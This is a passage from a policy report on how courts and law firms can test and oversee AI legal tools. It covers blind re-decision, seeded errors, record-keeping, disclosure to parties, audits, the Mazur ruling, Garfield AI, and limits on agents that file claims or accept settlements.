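*Blind re-decision* measures the tool's influence directly. The court takes closed files, gives each one to two judges who have never seen it, and shows the tool's proposed outcome to only one of them, chosen at random. If the judges who can't see the proposal reach the same outcome in 82% of files, and the judges who can see it do so in 96%, then seeing the proposal has produced a net shift of 14 percentage points.

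The shift is a net figure because some judges may react against the tool. If seeing the output pushed judges away from it in 10 cases per 1,000, it must have pulled them towards it in 150. With only 50 files, the true shift could plausibly be from about 2 to 26 points, while 500 files would narrow that range to roughly 10 to 18. At 20 minutes a file, the two sets of judges would need more than 330 hours in total to review 500 files, so small courts would have to share the work.

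This proves that the tool influences results, but not that the influence is bad. To find out whether it is, the court could send the files on which the two judges differed to a panel that doesn't know which judge saw the output. If the panel mostly preferred the assisted answers, that would reassure a court that had reserved the decision on grounds of competence. It would be less reassuring if the ground was authority, because the software still changed the judge's answer in about one case in seven.

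If both judges work from the same AI summary, the comparison won't detect the summary's influence, because it affects both of them. To measure that influence, the judge who can't see the tool's output has to work from the full file.

### Planting mistakes

A court also needs to know whether reviewers notice the tool's mistakes. It can plant mistakes in the output, known as *seeded errors*, and count how many they catch. Suppose they catch 31 of 50, or 62%. With so few seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result) runs from about 48% to 74%. If the tool then made serious mistakes in 50 of the next 1,000 live files, reviewers would miss about 19 of them, and plausibly anywhere from 13 to 26.

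The average may hide a larger problem with one type of mistake. For example, reviewers might catch 22 of 25 planted false statements but only nine of 25 planted omissions. The court would then know that its reviewers check what is written fairly well but need another way to find what is missing. The court should also include files with no planted mistakes, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise score 100%. And it should copy mistakes that the tool has really made, since an invented case is easier to spot than a missing text message.

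Planting mistakes in live cases would give the most realistic result, because people try harder when they know they are being tested, but it could harm the people whose cases are used. Airport security runs a similar test by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A screener who misses one harms nobody, because the weapon was never in the bag. But a judge who misses a planted mistake about a tenant's bank statement bases her finding on false evidence, and the court has to tell her and have her decide again before it issues the order. Judge Wingate's unreviewed draft reached the docket by accident, and a draft with a planted mistake could too. The tenant also never agreed to an experiment, and few judges would tolerate an administrator giving them false evidence.

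Closed files avoid most of these problems. The court can change the names and mix the files into ordinary work, so that reviewers know tests happen but not which files are tests. Fifty files at 20 minutes each take about 17 hours in total, or 100 minutes for each of ten judges. The method works less well for decisions about credibility, because a judge can't question a witness in a closed file.

The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing Learned Hand, a tool that writes research memos and draft rulings. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), the court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also allows live cases. The court evaluates the tool by what it expects of law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Those are sensible standards for a memo, but they don't measure whether its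 readers still think for themselves.

### Comparing reading time with file length

The cheapest test uses the software's own logs. Suppose they contain these times for a group of judges:

| Length of file | Median time before the judge records a finding | Time per page |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 9 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 60 pages | 12 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 300 pages | 13 minutes | 2.6 seconds |

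Nobody can read a page of evidence in 2.6 seconds, so these judges are probably deciding the longest cases from summaries. But they may have read paper copies, for example, or the parties may have agreed that only ten pages matter, so the court should ask before drawing conclusions.

A long time spent on a file is much weaker evidence than a short one, because a judge can leave the file open while she has lunch. Setting a minimum time per page would therefore mostly encourage judges to leave files open. It is more informative to check whether the judge opened particular documents, such as the tenant's bank statement, before she recorded her finding about the £600. Publishing times for groups rather than individuals would also reduce the temptation to game them.

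### What the record should hold

All these tests need records, as does anyone trying to prove who made a decision under the legal tests. In the tenant's case, a full record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Summary tool, version 3.2 | Finding other affected cases if a fault comes to light |
| Prompt and documents | "List everything each side says about the £600", with the ledger and both statements | Showing that nobody uploaded the bank statement |
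| Output | The list, unedited | Checking for mistakes and omissions |
| Provisional view | "Probably paid. Why else send the text?" | Comparing her view before and after she saw the draft |
| Changes | Deleted "inconsistent", added the bank withdrawal | Showing what she rejected or added |
| Decider | The judge's name and the time of her finding | Confirming that the right person decided |

The model version matters because suppliers change their models. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) evaluates the chatbots that 22 volunteer judges tried over about 14 weeks. An update to the model behind Microsoft Copilot changed the chatbots' behaviour so much that the court postponed their deployment by several weeks and retested them all.

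The record should also include the steps an agent took. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) describe asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 whether a US agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of environmental rules. In 18 minutes, the agent located 88,800 public comments, read a selection of them and wrote a memo with citations that a reader could check. Only its log showed that it had retrieved just the top ten results for each search, so it could easily have missed an objection that a single group raised. A judge who read only the memo wouldn't have known about this limit.

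Judges have good reasons to resist keeping some of these records. Courts traditionally keep notes and drafts secret so that judges can try out ideas and drop them. If the judge finally ruled against the tenant, the tenant's appeal would begin by citing the earlier entry, "probably paid." Judges who expected that would save "undecided" in every case, which would make the entry worthless.

Who holds the record matters for judicial independence. In many countries a ministry pays for the courts' software, and the government is often a party to cases. According to the Québec evaluation, the court found it hard to seek outside help because it had to prevent the justice ministry's technical choices from influencing what judges saw. Suppliers are also a risk. Ho and Martin point out that an AI company with a case before a judge could use her prompt history to adjust its strategy. They want suppliers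 to retain no data, so the court would have to keep its own copy for any record to exist.

Splitting the record would resolve much of this. The tool, version, documents and output could go on the case file, where the parties and an appeal court can see them. The provisional view and the judge's changes could stay sealed under judicial control, with the court publishing only totals. Standard prompts could go on the file because they reveal nothing about the judge's thinking, but her own questions probably belong under seal, since one like "what is the best answer to the tenant's text message?" reveals a good deal. The sealed part would then contain the best evidence of whether she decided for herself. A judge from another court could inspect it where there are strong signs of misconduct, but an ordinary challenger would not have access to it.

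### Telling the parties

The courts in Los Angeles and neighbouring Riverside County, which is also trying Learned Hand, require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document. So a judge who rewrites one sentence of a draft arguably has nothing to disclose. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew the courts were testing Learned Hand on their cases.

The best argument for disclosure is that the parties can't correct a summary they don't know about. In *VP Evans*, the tax tribunal judge described using Copilot, which gave the parties a chance to correct its summary, although only on appeal.

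Opponents of disclosure can reply that judges don't disclose their clerks' memos, and that a losing party would argue about the software instead of the disputed roof. Judges might also avoid useful tools, or use them without disclosing it. The comparison with clerks is weaker for a tool that a court uses in every case. A general notice that "this court may use AI" would satisfy almost nobody, because it gives the tenant nothing to check.

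It makes more sense to require the court to tell the parties only when a tool has selected or summarised material for a reserved decision, and to attach the output. The court wouldn't have to mention spelling corrections. It should give notice before the hearing, while an omission can still be fixed by email, because fixing it later may require an appeal.

Once its high-risk rules apply, the EU AI Act will require organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people to tell those people. This includes tools a judge only consults, if they are classed as high-risk. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, according to *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* (Mach, 2026). Consultation lets people object to the policy, but it doesn't tell a litigant whether or how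 AI was used in her case.

### Appeals and outside audits

The person who appeals knows the case and badly wants to find the mistake, and a successful appeal corrects it. But most people don't appeal, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings about which witness to believe. If 20 of 1,000 evicted tenants appeal and five win, the court learns almost nothing about the other 980 cases. It could learn more by having a judge from elsewhere read the full file in 50 randomly chosen cases that nobody appealed. The court would also need a way to reopen any case in which that judge found a serious mistake, so that it could be corrected.

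An outside audit can cover the whole system, including cases in which the losing party never suspected a problem. It also avoids relying on institutions to evaluate themselves. Learned Hand's maker says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026. In Britain, the Cabinet Office reviewed and agreed the methods for evaluating the Home Office's asylum tools, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, but both departments belong to the same government. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation by the borders and immigration inspector.

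The objections to audits are stronger for courts than for ministries. An auditor who reports that one judge overrides the software too rarely puts pressure on how she decides, which threatens her independence if the auditor works for the government. Audits also expose confidential files, cost money and go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Judges could reduce these risks by controlling access to the files while outside statisticians design the tests and publish the results without naming anyone. The court shouldn't be able to withhold results it dislikes.

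### Monitoring duties in Canada and the EU

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has set rules for federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer. The text in force before the latest amendments requires departments to monitor outcomes and preserves the government's right to test suppliers' software and let outsiders audit it. The directive sorts systems into four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two.

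A department determines its level by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On the risk questions, a department can therefore lower its apparent risk by not knowing how its own system works, which seems backwards.

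The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), propose a duty to document human overrides and use them to find and correct problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring among the improvements. Recording overrides helps improve a tool because each one points to a possible fault, but it is a poor way to catch rubber-stamping, since an official who approves everything produces no overrides to document.

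The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and reject the output. The systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An appeal can easily take longer, so a court should keep the logs until the deadline for appealing has passed and any appeal has ended. The Act also requires overseers to have the necessary training and authority. It doesn't expressly require a court to test whether its judges catch mistakes, so a court whose judges miss 19 out of 50 mistakes could comply fully without finding out.

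### Pilots with published results

The Québec evaluation openly reports its weaknesses, including the lack of a control group, which the court planned but dropped because supporting the judges took too much work. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% agreed that the chatbots were useful without undermining their judgment, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. These answers are weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the shoppers who rated products with the help of AI summaries often failed to notice the summaries' influence. However, the court had configured the chatbots to refuse to help with decisions, so there was less influence to notice.

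The court's own tests, in which it asked each of the nine chatbots ten questions, are more informative. The chatbot that reproduced passages from the judges' family law guide quoted accurately every time but gave only four complete answers. Another invented an author's first name, yet 90.9% of users' ratings for it were positive, and the evaluation suggests that users may not notice such rare failures. The court documented fewer than ten fabrications in the whole pilot, including its tests. That is encouraging for 893 sessions, but the count includes only fabrications that somebody noticed.

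When the Home Office piloted its tool for summarising asylum interviews, it compared 334 cases in a test group with 95 in a comparison group. It found that the tool made no difference to decision quality, but assessors checked only a sample of the decisions. Even if they had checked all 429 cases and a tenth had failed, a difference of up to about seven percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance. The Home Office also interviewed 11 users to look for over-reliance. None thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but the pilot did not test this with a blind comparison.

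Two Canadian appeal courts tested AI and reached opposite conclusions. Mach reports that several Quebec Court of Appeal judges tested legal AI software for several weeks and found problems that led the court to bar judges and staff from using it for the time being. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal tried AI summaries of its rulings and then adopted them permanently. During the test period, it published each summary only after the judge who had chaired the panel approved it. A summary written after the ruling can't change who wins that case, which helps explain why the courts decided differently.

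Scottish Legal News reports that judicial pilots in England and Wales have examined how much human checking AI output needs, which is closer to the right question. The government also plans to trial AI assistants that analyse case material and research the law for Crown Court judges. That trial would be a good opportunity for blind re-decision, since the courts could build in the comparison from the start.

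### A test environment run by judges

Ho and Martin propose that the US federal judiciary run its own "playground", a secure system in which judges and staff can try several leading models before anyone relies on them in live cases. Users would start with public records. They could put the same question to different models, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the answers with known outcomes. The system would record the model and version used each time. Contracts would bar suppliers from keeping the material or training on it, and require them to announce significant changes to their models.

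They prefer this to banning AI, letting each judge choose a product, or relying on Westlaw and Lexis. When they compared the open-meeting laws of ten states, Westlaw's tool gave no answer for Tennessee, which has such a law, and Claude Fable 5's answers were considerably more complete and accurate than Westlaw's for at least seven of the ten. They also want contracts that make it harder for suppliers to give judges a special version of their product. Uber once did something similar when it showed police regulators a fake version of its app, full of cars that didn't exist.

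The cost of Ho and Martin's proposed AI sandbox for courts looks manageable. Stanford's equivalent serves nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and costs tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. South Korea's Supreme Court, by contrast, has spent more than $7 million developing its own sentencing model. American judges and court staff can already experiment privately with a ChatGPT-based tool in the *AI sandbox* that the National Center for State Courts opened in January 2025. Ho and Martin's version would add a choice of leading models and put the judiciary in charge.

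The proposal is mainly about testing models, though, and a judge trying one out with time to spare behaves differently from a judge with thirty files to finish. The same system could also test judges by giving them public files from closed cases under realistic time limits. Half of the judges would work without the model's output, and the rest would see output with planted mistakes for them to find. The judiciary would have to persuade judges to take part, and the first volunteers would probably do better than their colleagues.

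## Reserved decisions in law firms and legal departments

In court, one judge usually makes most of the reserved decisions in a case. In a law firm, the client makes some, the lawyer makes others, and a supervisor answers for other people's work. Software can easily blur these roles. For example, a single tool might read an offer from the other side, assess it and draft an acceptance.

### The client, the lawyer and the supervisor

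Suppose the homeowner offers the builder £12,000 to end their dispute, and the builder's lawyer thinks he should hold out for more. If he wants to accept, she has to follow his instructions. In the United States, this duty comes from Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. The rule lets clients decide whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

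The lawyer decides what to advise and, after consulting the client, much of how to run the case. She also usually decides which documents are *privileged*, meaning that the client can withhold them from the other side, often because they contain legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client, but a lawyer's mistake can reveal that advice to the other side.

Signing a court filing is the lawyer's decision too. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and that evidence supports its factual claims or is likely to. A court that suspects otherwise can order her to explain what she did before signing. Judges almost never have to give such an explanation, so rubber-stamping is easier to prove against lawyers.

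Model Rule 5.3 requires supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers who help them act in line with the lawyers' own duties. In 2012 the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the rule's title, and lawyers now commonly read the rule as covering technology.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these duties to generative AI. Lawyers may start from an AI draft or analysis, but they may not leave it to AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Florida's bar had taken a similar position six months earlier. In *Using AI for Legal Tasks*, the retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere suggests settling, before using AI, what it may assist with and what must remain the lawyer's responsibility. For instance, AI may summarise a witness's testimony, but the lawyer decides which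 parts matter. This is close to a list of reserved decisions, but each lawyer draws it up alone, often with a deadline approaching, so a written list for the whole firm seems safer.

### *Mazur* and the conduct of litigation

In English law, the Legal Services Act 2007 also restricts six "reserved legal activities", including the conduct of litigation, to authorised people such as solicitors. The Act reserves kinds of work for qualified people, whereas a reserved decision in this report belongs to one named person.

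In September 2025 the High Court held in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Conducting litigation without authorisation is a crime, and many firms and law centres had let such staff start routine claims for years. The case began when Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to sue two clients who had refused to pay more than £50,000 in fees. The clients, who represented themselves, noticed that the man who had signed the claim as "Head of Commercial Litigation" had no practising certificate.

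In March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others*. Sir Colin Birss, who wrote the main judgment, held that the "conduct of litigation" means the tasks involved, while to "carry on" that conduct means to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. An unauthorised person may therefore do any of the tasks for a solicitor, who is still the one carrying on the litigation. *Carltona* similarly treats an official's decision as the minister's.

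The conduct of litigation covers fewer tasks than its name suggests. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation*, a guide from the solicitors' professional body, describes it as formal steps in proceedings, such as issuing a claim and serving court documents. According to the Court of Appeal, legal advice about a case, letters to the other side, evidence gathering and work before the claim begins probably don't count. Judges have disagreed about whether preparing witness statements counts, and the court left that question open. Issuing the builder's claim is therefore reserved work under the Act, but advising him to take £12,000 probably isn't, so a firm can't use the Act to find its most important decisions.

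The Law Society first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before it goes out. It dropped this argument after the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, accepted that staff could start simple debt claims by following detailed flow charts, without the solicitor knowing about each claim in advance. The court found that the Act required less prior approval than either body wanted. Some work needs approval in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and checks of a sample by the solicitor may be enough.

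Delegation still has limits. The legal executives' institute, which brought the appeal, accepted that a solicitor couldn't be responsible for claims her staff brought while she was on a year's sabbatical, though she would still be responsible during a week's holiday. Lady Justice Andrews asked whether the unauthorised person is "in truth" acting on the solicitor's behalf.

### What *Mazur* means for software

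The case was about people, so its application to software is uncertain. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice, notes that AI has no legal personality. A program therefore can't commit the offence, and the question is whether the solicitor using it still directs the litigation. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, doubts that she does if the software chooses the next step, writes the claim and triggers the filing, and she only nominally reviews its work. He compares her to a fuse, which doesn't direct the current but burns out when something goes wrong.

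A firm could argue that a solicitor who may check a sample of a clerk's claims may do the same with a program's. This is fairly convincing for software that follows a fixed flow chart, since it never skips a step, but less so for a language model that chooses the steps itself. Such a model might handle ordinary invoices perfectly but get every claim with a part-payment wrong. If part-payments are rare, a small random sample may contain none.

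The SRA's June 2026 rewrite of *Effective supervision* has only a short passage on AI, which requires appropriate human review and an authorised person who keeps ultimate responsibility. Its advice on supervising people is more useful. Supervisors who check only a sample should include work that nobody asked them to look at, and firms should record why they chose their arrangements. In one of its fictional cases, six paralegals use a detailed template to advise clients on new leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the advice is wrong for more than five years because the supervising partner never checks any of it. A disciplinary tribunal fines the firm £15,000. AI software could easily repeat this mistake more quickly.

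The guidance also describes signs that an unauthorised person has taken over a case, such as making substantive decisions about the proceedings, setting strategy, or dealing with the court as if responsible for the litigation. A firm could start its list of decisions and tasks reserved for people with these.

So far, regulators have mostly dealt with problems that leave much more evidence than a solicitor approving a program's strategy without thinking about it. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal, and its warning focuses on false citations and breaches of confidentiality. Court rules might eventually address unthinking approval. In its *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary is consulting on whether lawyers' use of AI needs such rules, excluding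 tools that only correct spelling or transcribe speech.

### Garfield AI

The SRA had already had to decide how much of a small claim software could handle when it authorised Garfield AI, a firm whose service is an AI litigation assistant, in 2025. The Law Gazette reports that the process took eight months. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in England's small claims court. It acts only for claimants and charges £2 a letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025).

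Clients of Garfield, an AI-driven law firm, upload the details of a debt, and its software prepares a letter demanding payment. If the debt remains unpaid, the software can draft the claim and apply for a default judgment, as Computer Weekly describes. The client must approve each step before the software takes it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority barred the system from proposing case law, a task it considered high-risk for language models, and named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's standards. Garfield says it won't advise on the merits of a case, according to the Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*.

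The client's approval and a solicitor's check serve different purposes. Only the client can decide whether to sue a customer who might place more orders, but a client who runs a café, for example, is unlikely to notice a legal mistake in a claim form. At launch, the firm's co-founder Philip Young, a lawyer, was reading the documents the system generated, and he planned to move to checking samples chosen by risk, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. After *Mazur*, that plan looks lawful for routine debts, provided a solicitor really controls the system.

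The ban on case law rests on doubts about the models' competence, so the SRA should revisit it as models improve. The lack of advice on the merits is harder to defend as a safeguard. It stops software from telling people whether they will win, but it also means that a client can approve every step without anyone having told her that her claim is weak. She has the authority to stop but may not have enough information to know that she should. This probably matters little for small undisputed invoices, and many of these clients couldn't afford a solicitor anyway, but it matters more once the customer disputes the debt.

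One such dispute reached trial on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, had used Garfield to claim £7,000 in unpaid fees and answer a counterclaim. Shortly before the hearing, Garfield instructed a human barrister, who made the oral arguments and handled cross-examination. The judge awarded the consultant the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. She had spent about £400 on AI fees, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*.

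Garfield says it has processed more than 600 claims and helped to recover nearly £500,000, mostly without a trial. That is about £800 a claim, and people often write off debts of that size because a lawyer would cost too much. These figures suggest that the service is useful, but they don't show how many claims were unfounded or how many people paid just to avoid court, and one trial victory is little evidence of either. The SRA now seems to regard such firms as less exceptional. It told the IBA's *Future of law* that it had authorised LawFairy, another AI-enabled firm, in the same way as any other.

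### Measuring a document review

For more than a decade, lawyers have let software make thousands of small choices in *document review*, the search for documents that one side in a lawsuit must show the other. A US federal court approved software-assisted review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. Firms can justify this delegation because they can measure how well it works.

Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers label some as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from these labels and selects 20,000. The lawyers read all 20,000 and find that 15,000 are relevant. To find out what the software missed, they draw a random sample of 2,000 from the other 80,000 and find ten relevant documents. That is 0.5%, which implies that the software missed about 400. Its *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is then:

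15,000 ÷ (15,000 + 400) ≈ 97%

An estimate based on only ten documents is imprecise. The software could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 190 to 735 relevant documents, so its recall is probably between 95% and 99%. At a minute per document, checking the sample takes 33 hours, while reading all 80,000 would take more than 1,300.

A lawyer's own sense of thoroughness is a poor substitute for testing a sample. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, lawyers believed that searches of about 40,000 documents had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but the searches had found about 20%. Under the ABA's Opinion 512, a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest.

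Recall gives every relevant document equal weight, although one of the 400 missed documents could be as important as the builder's "call it twelve" email. The estimate also depends on how accurately people check the sample. If they overlooked half of the relevant documents in it, the software missed about 800, and its recall was about 95%.

The lawyers also have to decide what "relevant" means in the case and how many missed documents they can accept, because the measurement doesn't settle either question. The number they accept should depend on what the software is used for. If 1,000 of the documents were privileged and the software found 97% of them, the other 30 could go to the opponent. American courts can order that such a disclosure doesn't waive the privilege, but the opponent's lawyers may already have read the advice. The same recall could therefore be high enough to let software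 choose relevant documents but too low to let it make the final privilege decisions.

### Why nobody can measure a settlement this way

People can check whether a document the software rejected was relevant by reading it, but if the builder settles for £12,000, they can't find out what the judge would have awarded him.

Suppose the builder's lawyer gives him an even chance of winning the full £18,000 and otherwise expects £12,000. On average, a trial would bring him £15,000, or £12,500 after the £2,500 of costs he can't recover either way. That is slightly more than the offer, but he might still accept it because the trial is nine months away and he needs the money now to pay his workers. Another builder with the same odds might refuse because he resents the accusation that his roof leaks. Both could be right, and if the second builder then loses the argument about the price and ends up with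 £9,500, that doesn't prove he should have settled.

In *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), Kiser, Asher and McShane compared the last settlement offers with the final results in 2,054 cases that didn't settle. Claimants ended up with no more than they had been offered in about 61% of cases, while defendants paid more than they could have settled for in about 24%. This is evidence that claimants tend to be too optimistic. But the study leaves out everyone who settled, and it judges each decision not to settle by the trial result, which nobody knew at the time.

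An insurer with 10,000 similar claims comes closest to being able to measure how good settlement decisions are. It could let software recommend settlements in a randomly chosen half of the claims and compare the total costs of the two halves. The result would be as reliable as the recall figure, but only because the insurer had already decided to judge settlements by total cost. The builder has one case, and only he can decide how much a quick payment is worth to him. Software can still estimate his chances of winning, and a firm can test those estimates against past trials.

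### Agents that file, send and accept

Artigliere warns that an AI agent could send the wrong file, disclose privileged information or enter the wrong deadline in a calendar. It could also repeat one mistake across many tasks before any lawyer saw it.

This affects how a solicitor should sample. Suppose an agent files 50 debt claims each working day, and one of each day's claims is faulty. If she checks a random 100 of the month's 1,000 claims at the end of the month, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 faulty ones, but all 20 defendants have already received a bad claim. If she checks five claims each day before they go out, she reads the same number and has a 41% chance of discovering the problem within the first week. Monthly sampling may be enough for an experienced clerk who files a few claims a day, but an agent needs earlier checks.

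Sending a message is often harder to undo than filing a claim. A firm can usually amend or withdraw a claim, at some cost, but it can't make the opponent forget an email that revealed the client's lowest acceptable price.

Accepting a settlement offer may be the most dangerous step to leave to AI. In England, a solicitor conducting a case generally has apparent authority to settle it, so the other side may be able to enforce a deal that the client never approved. If an AI agent sends the acceptance from the solicitor's email account, it will look to the other side as if the solicitor sent it.

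Clients can give authority in advance, which makes some acceptances safe to automate. The builder might instruct his lawyer to accept any offer of at least £14,000, so that an agent only has to compare each offer with that figure. But if the homeowner offers £14,500 in 24 monthly instalments, provided the builder also repairs the roof, the figure is high enough, yet the builder never agreed to wait two years or do more work. An agent should therefore accept only an offer to pay at least the authorised sum by a fixed date with no other terms, and pass everything else to the lawyer. The firm should enforce this by limiting the agent's access to email and filing systems, just as a court can block an order until the judge has recorded a finding.

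### A sample list for a firm

A firm can draw up its list in the same way as a court, by going through one type of case at a time. For ordinary civil disputes, it might begin with these entries:

| Reserved decision | Who makes it | What software may do | If in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we make, accept or refuse this offer? | The client, on the lawyer's advice | Set out the terms and estimate the range of results | Send no reply |
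| What should we advise about the risks? | The lawyer running the case | Find cases and draft questions for the client | Ask a second lawyer |
| What counts as relevant, and how many misses can we accept? | The lawyer in charge of the review | Rank documents and draw samples | Treat the document as relevant |
| Is this document privileged? | A named reviewing lawyer | Flag likely documents | Hold it back |
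| Is this filing ready to sign? | The lawyer who signs it | Draft it and check the citations | Call the lawyer or her substitute |
| Which claims can go out without individual approval? | The supervising partner | Report volumes and errors | Approve each claim |

The fifth row differs from a court's list because a firm can't always wait. A court can usually delay an order until the judge is free, but a client may lose the right to sue if nobody files by midnight. The firm therefore needs a substitute who can decide that evening.

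The firm should also consider where it records these decisions. Artigliere notes that prompts, outputs and logs may be privileged in some cases and may have to be disclosed to the other side in others. A note explaining why the client refused an offer should be kept with the legal advice rather than in a general activity log.

A legal department can use much the same list, but its client is the company, so the first row must replace "the client" with a named manager who has authority to settle up to a stated sum. Its lawyers may also face pressure from their employer. The SRA warns that a company's own AI tools may not suit legal work, and that its interest in using more AI may conflict with its solicitors' professional duties. If the sales team wants an agent to accept customers' contract terms automatically, the head of legal should set the list of terms it may accept, and the sales team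 shouldn't be able to change that list.
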